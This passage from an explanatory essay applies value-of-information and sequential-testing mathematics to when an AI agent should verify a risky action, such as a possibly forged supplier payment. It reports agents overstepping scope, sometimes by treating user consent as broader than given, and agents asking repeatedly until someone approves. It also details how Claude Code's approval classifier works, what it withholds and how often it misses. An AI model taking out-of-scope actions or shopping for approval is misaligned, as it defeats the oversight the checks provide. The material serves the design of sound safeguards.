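A simpler rule would be to check whenever the agent's confidence is below a fixed level, such as 90%. The payments agent is 95% sure of the instruction, so it would pay the $40,000 without calling. Its expected loss would be $2,000, when calling would have reduced this to $125.20, including the cost of the call. If the company raised the level to 99%, the agent would call about the $40,000 payment, but also about a $300 payment, where no answer could change its decision.

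The right confidence level depends on the amount. To pay without calling, the agent should be at least 97.3% sure of a $1,000 instruction and at least 99.93% sure of a $40,000 one. A designer could set a separate level for each amount, but would need the value-of-information formula to calculate each one.

Dong and colleagues describe two games in which an agent with a 90% confidence threshold asked too many questions in one and too few in the other. In the first, it took 17 questions to identify an alpaca, although it had already guessed correctly after eight, when its confidence was 55%. The value-of-information method stopped at eight because the reward was only one point, too little to justify asking more questions to be more certain. In the second, a medical game, the threshold agent reached 90% confidence after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information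 method went on to a thirteenth question, by which time its diagnosis had changed to constipation.

Another popular rule is to ask whichever question would reduce uncertainty the most. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which depends only on probabilities. By this measure, the phone call removes about 71% of the agent's uncertainty about the instruction, whether the payment is $300 or $40,000. Yet the call is worth nothing for the $300 payment and $644.80 for the $40,000 one. Howard objected in 1966 that, in a theory based only on probabilities, losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper convey the same amount of information if they are equally likely.

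His main example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. Without more information, its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to this. Learning the rivals' lowest bid would add 27/96, which is 27 times as much, although that bid's range is only twice as wide. If the company knows the rivals' lowest bid, it can bid just below it and win whenever the contract looks profitable. If it knows only its own cost, it still has to guess what bid will win. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains.

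*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* tests whether taking the stakes into account makes a difference by changing only the size of the possible loss and keeping the action and the evidence the same. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones, and it let no harmful action through at the high level. A rule based only on uncertainty checked every case, yet let harmful actions through in 28.2% of the high-loss cases. A version of AMV-Guard that ignored the size of the loss let them through in 64.2%.

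At the medium level, however, AMV-Guard also let harmful actions through in 64.2% of cases. It is not designed to prevent harm that its loss figures rate as a smaller loss than the checks, so it will let serious harm through if a designer sets those figures too low.

### Can an agent supply the probabilities?

The formula needs the probability that the instruction is bad and the probability of each answer, and language models are often badly wrong about their own chances of success. But the agent's estimates only have to be accurate enough to lead to the right decision. For the $40,000 payment, the agent should call whenever the chance of a bad instruction is between about 0.07% and 28%, then pay if the instruction is confirmed and refuse otherwise. An agent that estimated the chance at 1% or 20% when it was really 5% would still make the right decisions.

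Overconfidence is the main danger. An agent that thinks the chance of a bad instruction is one in 10,000 will pay without calling, and if the true chance is 5%, this costs the company an extra $1,875 per email on average. Calling unnecessarily when the instruction is almost certainly good costs only about $26 on average, which is $10 for the call plus $16 for the 2% chance of an $800 wrongful refusal.

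Setting a minimum for the estimated chance of a bad instruction therefore makes sense. AMV-Guard similarly keeps its estimates between 1% and 99%. With a 1% minimum, the payments agent would call before paying a new account any amount between about $2,720 and $1.5 million, unless it already thought the instruction was so likely to be bad that it should refuse. Some calls would turn out to be unnecessary, but the company would not have to trust the model's confidence.

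Even a small amount of past data can improve the estimates a great deal. In ToolSandbox, relying on raw confidence let harmful actions through in 66% of cases. Fitting AMV-Guard's probabilities to a tenth of the training data cut that to 3.4%, although the program then allowed only 86% of the safe actions. With half of the data, it allowed all the safe actions and none of the harmful ones. But about two-thirds of the proposed actions in that test were harmful, so even a small sample contained plenty of bad examples. A company that sees a few frauds a year would take much longer to collect as many.

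The reliability of the call is harder to estimate than the chance of a bad instruction. The company will soon learn how often the call confirms good instructions, because it gets so many of them. It will take much longer to learn how often the call confirms bad ones, since those are rare and some go unnoticed. This estimate doesn't have to be exact either. At $40,000, the call is worth making as long as it confirms fewer than about 37% of bad instructions.

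A company that doesn't use the formula still needs these estimates. Raiffa and Schlaifer considered cases like this one, where someone can collect evidence only once or has to pay a substantial fixed cost each time. They wrote that the decision whether to collect any "must always depend critically on the prior distribution", meaning the probabilities held beforehand. A company that tells its agent to call before any payment above $2,720 to a new account is making the same choice as one that puts the chance of a bad instruction at 1%.

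## Choosing what to ask and whom

Besides making a phone call, the agent could check the $40,000 payment by replying to the email, looking in the supplier's file, or asking whoever sent the order a personal question. The best choice depends on how much each answer should change the agent's estimate and on the resources each check uses, including the time of anyone it interrupts.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of an answer: how much more probable the answer is if the instruction is bad than if it is good. The phone call confirms 5% of bad instructions and 98% of good ones, so a confirmation has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.98, or about 0.05. The agent updates its estimate by multiplying:

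odds after the answer = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before the call, the odds of a bad instruction are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Paying is better than refusing when the odds are below K / L, which is 800 / 40,000, or 0.02. An answer can therefore change the decision from refusing to paying only if its ratio is below 0.02 / 0.053, or about 0.38.

Here are three checks on the payment, with assumed pass rates for the email reply and the lookup:

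| Check | Good instructions that pass | Bad instructions that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of a bad instruction after a pass | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the same email thread | 98% | 80% | 0.82 | 4.1% | $0 |
| Phone call to a number on file | 98% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.27% | $644.80 |
| Lookup: is the account already in the supplier's file? | 40% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.07% | $294 |

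Passing the lookup is the strongest evidence in the table, but the lookup is worth less than the call because most good instructions fail it. The agent should still start with the lookup, since it costs almost nothing and interrupts nobody. If the account is in the file, a call is no longer worth $10; otherwise, the agent calls. The expected loss stays at about $125 per email, and the agent makes 38% fewer calls.

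Checking the email against the file works only if the file is independent of the email. If a clerk has already updated the file because of the same forged message, the check will return the forged information.

### A reply in the same thread

Suppose the agent answers the email and asks the manager to confirm the new account. A forger who controls the thread will say yes, which is why the table assumes that 80% of bad instructions pass. For 10,000 emails, the results are:

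| Reply | Good | Bad | Total loss if the agent pays | Total loss if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 9,310 | 400 | $16,000,000 | $7,448,000 |
| Not confirmed | 190 | 100 | $4,000,000 | $152,000 |

The agent should refuse after either reply, so its expected loss is $760 per email whether or not it asks. Asking does harm if the agent treats "yes" as permission, because paying every confirmed bill loses about $1,615 per email.

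Two agents made this mistake in a two-week security exercise described in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026). They rightly distrusted an email, but then tried to confirm it was genuine by messaging the owner's chat account, which might have been compromised.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's rules on proving identity online, forbids using email as the separate channel for such a check. It allows the phone network with restrictions, and advises looking for warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card. It treats changing the registered number as seriously as issuing a new credential, so the "number on file" in the payment example should not be one that recently arrived by email.

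A safe channel doesn't help if the person at the other end doesn't know the answer. The manager knows which invoice they meant and whether they wrote the email. But a manager who has been fooled will honestly confirm the fraudster's bank account, even face to face. The supplier knows whether the account is theirs, but not which invoice the manager meant.

### When a little information is worth nothing

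The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a small amount of information can have no value at all, even when a larger amount is valuable. The payment example shows the same pattern if the share of bad instructions that a check confirms varies, while it still confirms 98% of good ones:

| Bad instructions confirmed | Value for a $40,000 bill | Value for a $15,200 bill |
|---|---|---|
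| 98% (the answer reveals nothing) | $0 | $0 |
| 80% | $0 | $136.80 |
| 50% | $0 | $364.80 |
| 37% | $4.80 | $463.60 |
| 20% | $344.80 | $592.80 |
| 5% | $644.80 | $706.80 |

For the $40,000 bill, improving the check from 98% to 50% gains nothing. Below about 37%, every percentage point is worth $20.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem. Let θ be the amount of information, with zero meaning none. The conditions are:

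- There are finitely many possible states of the world and finitely many possible answers.
- The probability of each answer in each state changes smoothly with θ at zero (in mathematical terms, it has a derivative there).
- Some best decision rule changes continuously as θ falls to zero, and at zero it prescribes the same action whatever the answer.

The marginal value of information at zero is then zero. More information makes some answers likelier and others less likely, but in each state the probabilities still add up to one, so these changes cancel out if the agent does the same thing after every answer. The agent can gain only by acting differently after different answers, and it hardly does so when θ is tiny.

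The $15,200 bill does not meet the last condition. Paying and refusing are equally good before the check, so even a weak answer is enough to choose between them.

A check that rarely finds anything can also violate that condition if what it finds is conclusive. Suppose a lookup finds proof that an instruction is good for 1% of good instructions and never for a bad one. The agent can then safely pay the bills it has proof for, which saves an average of $7.60 per email.

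Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the result depends on how one measures information. He measures it by how far the answers move the agent's beliefs on average. A small amount of information has value if it is the most useful information of that amount, but if it is the least useful, it is worthless from almost any starting belief. A designer who can get only a little information should therefore prefer a check that is occasionally decisive to one that is always vague.

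### Lookups and dry runs

A lookup helps only if its result would be different for a bad instruction. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for an agent that has to find the right record. If its lookups return the same results whether one record matches or two, the agent will act just as often in both cases unless it asks someone, even if its instructions tell it to be more cautious.

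They tested 36 older agents on 16 tasks, such as cancelling the flight reservation of a named customer. When only one reservation matched, the agents cancelled it or did the equivalent in 80% of runs. When two matched, the result depended on what the search returned:

| Search result when two records match | Runs in which the older agents acted |
|---|---|
| The first record only | 79% |
| The first record and a count of two | 54% |
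| Both records | 20% |

Three newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, never acted when the search counted or listed both records. When it returned one record and gave no sign of another, they acted in at least 93% of runs, so even these models depended on the search tool to show that a second record existed.

Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 older agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then changed the lookup to require a street address and return only an account that matched it. When the user was truthful and knew the address, this made the error impossible, and the agents completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when only one customer had that name and postcode.

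People can make lookups more useful by stating their assumptions. In another set of tasks, a user asked an agent to delete a folder or deactivate an account that was still in use. When the user wrongly said that the folder was empty or the account unused, 27 agents went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user said nothing about whether it was in use. A manager who writes "the supplier's new details are in the signed contract" similarly gives the payments agent something to verify.

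A dry run shows the agent what a command would change without changing anything. Before deleting "old branches", the agent could use one to list the branches that would be deleted and see that some are on the shared server. But the dry run cannot show whether the user wants those deleted. Similarly, a dry run of the $40,000 payment would look normal even if the account belonged to a thief.

### Claude Code's automated check

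Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a separate language model call that allows or blocks actions. According to Anthropic, read-only tools skip the classifier, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's reasoning or other text, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had implicitly approved. It does not receive tool output either, since an attacker could plant instructions in a web page or file. In Anthropic's tests, adding both kinds of text made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. Removing the user's messages too let even fewer dangerous actions through, but made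 the classifier block things the user had plainly asked for.

The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it looks again and reasons before deciding.

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real cases of overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. At the measured error rates, a block multiplies the odds of a real problem by about 200, and a pass multiplies them by about 0.17. If a check on payments had the same error rates, a pass would lower the chance of a bad instruction from 5% to about 0.9%, and the phone call would still be worth making.

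In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic could not fix this by changing the classifier's instructions without doing more harm than good. By August 2026, it had made some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, impossible to approve in auto mode, even when the user seems to have agreed to them. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted in its experiment with paid testers.

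An independent test gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three products 128 tasks, many of them deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions. The checker missed 13 of them the first time, then 10 and 16 when the researchers submitted the same actions again.

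These results differ from Anthropic's largely because the studies count different things as misses. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones.

Their results also show that checkers can miss wrongful actions when tool outputs are hidden from them. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In one test run across several models, checkers given the rules but not the outputs missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations, compared with 4% when they could also see the outputs. Trusted software can reduce this trade-off by fetching a few relevant facts itself. Claude Code now does this before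 some destructive commands, showing the classifier whether unsaved work could be lost.

### Wording a clarifying question

When no lookup can settle what an instruction means, the agent has to ask. It should consider the actions it might take and ask a question whose answer will show which one the user wants. "Are you sure you want to clean up the old branches?" fails, because the user will say yes whichever branches they meant. "Should I delete only the copies on your machine, or the ones on the shared server too?" works, because each answer leads to a different command. The question should also allow the answer "neither", in case the agent has misunderstood the whole request.

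In Zhao and colleagues' simulated shop, two of the newest models changed records 14 times after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of these changes followed an answer that didn't distinguish between the two customers, and none followed an answer that did.

An agent could ask which owner, environment and component it may act on. Most of the rules that Yang and colleagues added specified these, for example by limiting the agent to test files that belong to Alex and are part of the login system. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with these rules, none proposed an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. The researchers took the rules from the answer key, so they did not test whether users would state them correctly. One question about scope at the start could replace many later ones if the agent keeps the answer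 as a standing rule.

Multiple-choice questions work well when the agent is unsure what an instruction means, but they are a poor way to verify a fact. A supplier who is asked "Is the account ending in 4471 yours?" may say yes without checking. Asking the supplier to read out the account number is better, because someone who doesn't know it cannot simply agree.

The agent can also learn by acting and waiting to be corrected. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) calculates a value of information for actions as well as questions, based on how well the agent could act after a correction from the user. Acting first makes sense for a draft email or a calendar entry, but not for a payment that could go to a thief, because the money would be gone before anyone corrected the mistake.

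### What a confirmation must show

A confirmation should state what will happen, to whom or what, and how much is involved. "Proceed with the supplier payment?" leaves out everything the manager needs to check. A better version is: "Send $40,000 to the account ending in 4471 for invoice 2216. We have never paid this account. Earlier payments went to the account ending in 0932." The last two sentences matter most because they show what is unusual about the payment.

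Kodathala and colleagues say an approval protects people only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that follows. Software outside the agent's control should therefore write the approval request from the actual command, since a mistaken or hijacked agent may describe the command wrongly. The approval should expire, work only once and become invalid if any detail of the action changes. Similarly, European payment rules require that the code a payer enters be valid only for the amount and recipient the payer saw.

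The researchers tested the idea with 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read a message generated from the command. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part, so the results don't show how much a busy manager would notice. Even an accurate message cannot help a manager who already believes that the thief's account belongs to the supplier.

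### Identity challenges

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received messages and then a call that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Lepido (2024) reported in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* that the caller imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent convincingly and wanted help with a secret currency transaction. The executive asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment.

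The question worked because the answer was recent and the caller apparently had no way to find it. The executive was already suspicious because the number was unfamiliar and the voice sounded slightly mechanical. An agent would need a rule for when to challenge a caller who sounds genuine. It should also avoid questions whose answers are in the manager's mailbox, since a forger may be reading it.

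Standard security questions are much weaker. Bursztein and Caron (2015), in *New Research*, reported on hundreds of millions of answers from Google accounts. An attacker who guessed "pizza" once would have a 19.7% chance of naming an English-speaking user's favourite food. Some 37% of people gave false answers to be safer, but many chose the same false answers, which made guessing easier.

Their figures are detailed enough to calculate what such questions would be worth for the $40,000 payment, if every bad instruction came from an impostor with ten guesses:

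| Question | Owner remembers the answer | Impostor guesses it | Likelihood ratio of a correct answer | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% | 0.09 | $462.40 |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% | 0.20 | $270.40 |
| Both | 59% | 1% | 0.02 | $428.40 |

Passing both questions is the strongest evidence that someone is the manager, but asking both is worth less than asking only for the city, because it turns away 41% of genuine managers. A fraudster who has researched the manager would do better than these guessers, who know nothing about the manager.

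NIST now forbids security questions when people set up passwords. It also no longer accepts a prompt that only asks someone to compare two codes and tap "approve", because attackers send such requests repeatedly until a tired user approves one. The user must instead transfer a code from one device to the other. For the payments agent, that could mean sending a code to the manager's registered phone and having the manager type it into the company's payment system, which shows the amount and the new account.

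## Deciding when enough has been checked

Once a phone call has confirmed the new account, the chance that the $40,000 instruction is bad is 0.27%. The agent could pay now or ask somebody else first. Statisticians worked out in the 1940s how to make this kind of choice, and their method is easiest to follow in odds. A confirmation multiplies the odds of a bad instruction by 0.051, and a failure to confirm multiplies them by 47.5 (95% divided by 2%).

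| Answers so far | Odds of a bad instruction | Chance of a bad instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0526 | 5% |
| One confirmation | 0.0027 | 0.27% |
| Two confirmations | 0.00014 | 0.014% |
| One confirmation, one failure | 0.13 | 11% |
| One failure to confirm | 2.5 | 71% |

The rows with two answers assume that the calls are independent, meaning that the person who answers the second call is no more likely to be fooled if the first person was.

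### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the US Navy compared projectile designs by firing them in pairs a fixed number of times, such as 1,000. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture in an open course on economics, tells how Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this was wasteful, since an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis couldn't fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published the solution, now called the sequential probability ratio test. For the payments agent, it works like this:

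1. The company chooses the share of good instructions it is willing to refuse, α, and the share of bad instructions it is willing to pay, β.
2. It sets an upper limit A = (1 − β) / α and a lower limit B = β / (1 − α).
3. The agent starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each answer.
4. If the ratio reaches A or more, the agent refuses. If it falls to B or less, the agent pays. Otherwise it asks again.

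Wald's formulas come from two inequalities. Any series of answers that leads the agent to refuse is at least A times as probable for a bad instruction as for a good one. The agent refuses a share 1 − β of bad instructions and a share α of good ones, so 1 − β must be at least A × α. Similarly, β can be at most B × (1 − α). The formulas treat both inequalities as equalities, which would be exact if the ratio always landed on a limit.

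In practice the ratio usually jumps past the limit, so the test makes fewer errors than the company allowed for. Suppose the company accepts 5% false alarms and 1% misses, so that A is 19.8 and B is 0.0105. One failure to confirm raises the ratio to 47.5, and the agent refuses. One confirmation lowers it to 0.051, which is still above B, so the agent calls again. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.0026, which is below B, and the agent pays. Overall, the agent refuses about 2% of good instructions and pays about 0.26% of bad ones. It makes an average of about two calls for a good instruction and 1.1 for a bad one. In a QuantEcon simulation with targets of 5% and 10%, the actual error rates were also lower, at 1.2% and 2.2%. Wald acknowledged that his formulas could make a test longer than necessary.

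Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one, whether the instruction is good or bad. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* reports that it needs roughly a third to a half as many observations as a fixed-length test when the observations follow a bell curve.

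The theorem assumes that there are exactly two possibilities, that the tester knows how probable each answer is under both, and that the observations are independent. A payments agent meets none of these conditions exactly. For example, "bad" covers several faults, and a call to the supplier will expose a thief's account far more often than it will reveal that a manager chose the wrong invoice. The theorem is also about minimising the number of observations, which minimises their total cost only if each one costs the same. In *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1950), Wald and Wolfowitz note that their proof relied on cost rising linearly with the number of observations. If each call annoys the supplier's staff more than the last, the test that needs the fewest calls may not have the lowest cost.

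### Setting the limits from the costs

Wald's test leaves the company to choose its error rates. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, started instead from the costs of wrong actions and of further observations. For two actions and a fixed cost per observation, they solved the problem explicitly. If p is the chance that the instruction is bad and c is the cost of a call, the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve, J(p), is:

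J(p) = min { pL, (1 − p)K, c + E[J(p′)] }

The three terms are the expected losses from paying, refusing and calling. After a call, the agent faces the same choice with a new probability p′, so J appears on both sides of the equation.

QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* derives a simple rule. The agent should make another call only while p is between two limits, which stay the same however many calls it has already made. When p is close to 0 or 1, stopping costs almost nothing, while another call still costs c. Since p rises and falls with the likelihood ratio, this is Wald's test again, but the limits on the ratio now depend on the costs and the starting probability. If a call costs KL / (K + L) or more, the two limits meet and the agent should never call. For the $40,000 payment, this threshold is about $784, whatever the starting probability.

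The agent should use K / L, or 0.02, as the limit for deciding whether to pay or refuse only once it has finished asking. One confirmation takes the odds well below this limit, but a failure to confirm on another call would still change the agent's decision. If calls are free, the agent should therefore make another one, according to the rule about free evidence in *Sequential Decisions*.

Even at $10 a call, the agent should make a second call after one confirmation if it can find an independent person to ask, because the chance that the instruction is bad is still above the break-even point of 0.07%. Allowing a second call lowers the total expected cost, including the calls, from $125.20 to about $54. After two confirmations the chance falls to 0.014%, so the agent should pay.

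### A payment that needs two calls

If the payment rises to $400,000 and a wrongful refusal still costs $800, paying is better than refusing only if the odds are below 0.002. One confirmation leaves them at 0.0027, so the agent would refuse whatever it heard. An agent that looks only one question ahead therefore sees no benefit in a $10 call and never makes it. It refuses every time, for an expected loss of $760.

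Two confirmations would bring the odds down to 0.00014, well below the limit. To find out whether that is worth two calls, the agent starts with what it would do after the last possible call and works backwards:

| Answers so far | Expected loss if it stops | Expected loss if it calls again | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two confirmations | $55 (pay) | No calls left | Pay |
| One confirmation, then one failure | $710 (refuse) | No calls left | Refuse |
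| One confirmation | $798 (refuse) | $80 | Call |
| One failure to confirm | $229 (refuse) | $239 | Refuse |
| None | $760 (refuse) | $99 | Call |

The third row is calculated from the first two. After one confirmation, another call has a 97.8% chance of confirming too, which leads to a loss of $55, and a 2.2% chance of failing, which leads to a loss of $710. The average loss is about $70, and the call itself adds $10. The last row is calculated from the third and fourth rows in the same way.

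The $99 in the last row is about $80 in expected losses from wrong decisions plus $19 for calls, since the agent makes the second call only if the first one confirms the request. Planning two calls ahead saves about $661 per email. With two calls available, the agent should refuse without calling only when the payment is above about $5.7 million, compared with $294,000 with one. Refusing a valid $5 million payment would cost most companies more than $800, so the $5.7 million threshold is mainly useful as an illustration of how much a second independent source adds.

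According to *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on the mathematics of stopping, looking only one step ahead is optimal when a problem is "monotone", meaning that once the one-step rule recommends stopping, it would keep recommending it whatever the next observations showed. The $400,000 payment isn't monotone, because the rule recommends stopping at the start, but if the agent called anyway and got a confirmation, it would recommend another call. AMV-Guard catches cases like this by searching for pairs of checks, though it would miss a payment that needed three.

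Blackwell and colleagues also worked backwards. They found the best procedure with a maximum number of observations, then removed the maximum. For the $400,000 payment, a third independent call would lower the total from $99 to about $76. Allowing unlimited calls would lower it to about $34, though a real company would run out of independent people to ask. With no maximum, the agent would pay once the odds were below about 0.00003, refuse once they were above about 67, and otherwise call again.

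### Two answers from the same source

The two-call plan fails if both calls reach the same deceived person. Suppose a fraudster has persuaded a clerk at the supplier that the new account is genuine. The clerk will confirm it today and confirm it again tomorrow, so the second answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 0.0027. An agent that treats the answers as independent will pay. If all repeated answers simply match the first one, the plan has these expected costs for the $400,000 payment:

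- $1,000 from bad payments
- $15 from wrongful refusals
- $19 from calls

The total of $1,034 is worse than the $760 for refusing everything. The agent would have done better with no phone.

But the calls don't have to be perfectly independent. The plan assumes that the second call confirms 5% of the bad instructions that got past the first, and the plan is still better than refusing everything as long as that share is below about 71%. The company should therefore look for a second person who is unlikely to have been fooled in the same way, such as a director whose number comes from the signed contract. Calling a colleague who sits next to the clerk and has read the same email would add much less.

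Asking a language model the same thing several times has the same weakness. If a model approves 90% of good instructions and 20% of bad ones, one approval multiplies the odds that an instruction is bad by 0.22. Eight independent approvals would multiply them by about 0.000006, enough to justify almost any payment. But if the model approves certain bad instructions because of how they are worded, it will probably approve them all eight times, so eight approvals provide little more evidence than one. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) collect eight verdicts on each plan an agent makes and treat them as independent, though they acknowledge that repeated verdicts may be correlated.

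A company can test for this with past cases by taking the known bad instructions that the first check passed and counting how many the second check also passed. But this group is tiny. If a company has seen 100 bad instructions and the first check passed 5% of them, it has about five cases for judging the second check.

### Asking until someone says yes

An agent that wants to finish its task may keep asking until it gets permission. Suppose it calls up to ten people about a bad instruction and stops at the first confirmation. If each person independently has a 5% chance of confirming it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Nearly every good instruction will be confirmed too. A confirmation obtained this way therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.40, compared with 0.051 for one from a single planned call. It would leave the odds that the instruction is bad at 0.021, slightly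 too high to justify the $40,000 payment.

The error is to discard the refusals. If three people fail to confirm the account and a fourth confirms it, the full set of answers multiplies the odds that the instruction is bad by about 5,500, and no sensible agent would pay. An agent that counts every answer can stop whenever it likes without introducing bias. Parmigiani (2012) explains in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* that the rule for stopping depends only on the answers already seen, so it contributes the same factor to the probability of the data whether the instruction is good or bad, and the factor cancels out. The agent does need an accurate record, because the bias would return if compaction reduced the four calls to "the supplier confirmed the account".

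Wald's test also limits the damage from persistent asking. Suppose the agent pays only when the ratio is 0.001 or lower. Every series of answers that leads to payment is then at most a thousandth as probable for a bad instruction as for a good one. Summed over all such series, the chance of paying on a bad instruction is at most one in a thousand, however long the agent keeps asking. A rule that allows a 5% error at each new call has no such limit. The limit depends on the likelihood ratios being right, so it doesn't protect against the deceived clerk. Guarding against someone who learns the rule and plans the answers in advance is harder and needs a different kind of test.

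### Handing a task to a stronger model

The same mathematics applies when an agent asks a stronger model for help. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a small model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through. Let b be the small model's chance of success, q the larger model's chance, L the loss from a wrong answer, H the cost of handing over, and R the cost of the small model's remaining steps. Finishing the task has an expected cost of R + (1 − b)L, and handing it over has an expected cost of H + (1 − q)L. The small model should therefore hand over when

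b < q − H/L + R/L

This formula compares handing over now with finishing the whole task, but leaves out the option of working a little longer and then deciding. Shaikh tested how much that matters in a simulation of 40,000 tasks with 40 steps each. The small model succeeded at 60% of tasks and the larger one at 90%. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each step.

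| Rule | Correct answers | Cost of steps and handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Larger model only | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| The formula above | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| One fixed limit, chosen by trial | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Limits found by working backwards | 96.0% | 0.111 |

At the first step, the formula requires a confidence of 82.8%. The small model starts at 60%, so it handed over 62% of its tasks after a single step. Working backwards from the last step gives a required confidence of only 2% early on, because the agent loses little by taking another step and gains more evidence. The requirement rises slowly to 8%, then jumps to 75% at the last step, when there is nothing more to learn. This formula makes the agent ask too soon, while the one-step rule for the $400,000 payment never made it ask, because both ignore what the agent could learn later.

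The fixed limit did almost as well as working backwards, so a designer with good test data may not need the full calculation. Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from some rules beating the larger model, because the simulation gave that model the same chance of success on every task, whereas real models tend to fail on the same hard tasks.

Bad estimates did far more damage than using a simple rule did. When Shaikh made 30% of the small model's failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Requests for help also fell, from 47% of tasks to 37%, because the small model assigned high confidence to wrong answers. Treating related signals as independent did less harm. When each signal was partly correlated with the one before, the total cost rose only from 0.153 to 0.158. The case of the deceived clerk is more dangerous because the second answer repeats the first completely.

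Shaikh also ran a small test on 257 programming tasks with real models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one solved 80.9%. With a fixed limit of 50%, the small model handed 37% of tasks to the larger one, on average 29% of the way through. Together they solved 74.7%, while generating 2% fewer tokens (pieces of text) than the small model alone. Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding gave about the same accuracy as handing over early, but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone.

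These counts treat tokens from both models as equal, but the larger model's tokens cost more, so the saving in money is smaller. The test also used a fixed limit throughout, and it remains unknown whether working backwards would improve on that limit with real models. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed.

### When checking leads to changes

Agents often check a plan, revise it if it fails, and check it again. This is riskier than the checks discussed so far, which leave what they examine unchanged. If the supplier's clerk wrongly rejects a valid account number, an agent that changes the number may turn a good payment into a bad one. Wu and colleagues propose a stopping rule called VRR-Stop for these loops.

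The rule uses the chance f that a revision fixes a faulty plan and the chance d that it damages a sound one. If b is the current chance that the plan is sound, one more revision changes that chance by (1 − b)f − bd on average. The agent should stop once this is zero or less, which happens when

b ≥ f / (f + d)

If revisions fix 40% of faulty plans and damage 10% of sound ones, for example, the agent should stop revising once it is 80% sure the plan is sound. Wu and colleagues found that the right limit varied from 29% to 95% between settings, so no single confidence level would suit them all. The checker's errors don't change this limit, but they affect the agent's estimate of how likely the plan is to be sound. VRR-Stop estimates those errors from repeated verdicts, and estimates how often revisions fix or damage plans from up to 300 labelled revisions.

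The researchers tried the rule on school mathematics problems, in one favourable setting and in others where deliberately mismatched prompts made revisions harmful. The figures are the shares of final answers that were correct:

| Setting | No revisions | Always five revisions | VRR-Stop | Cautious fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
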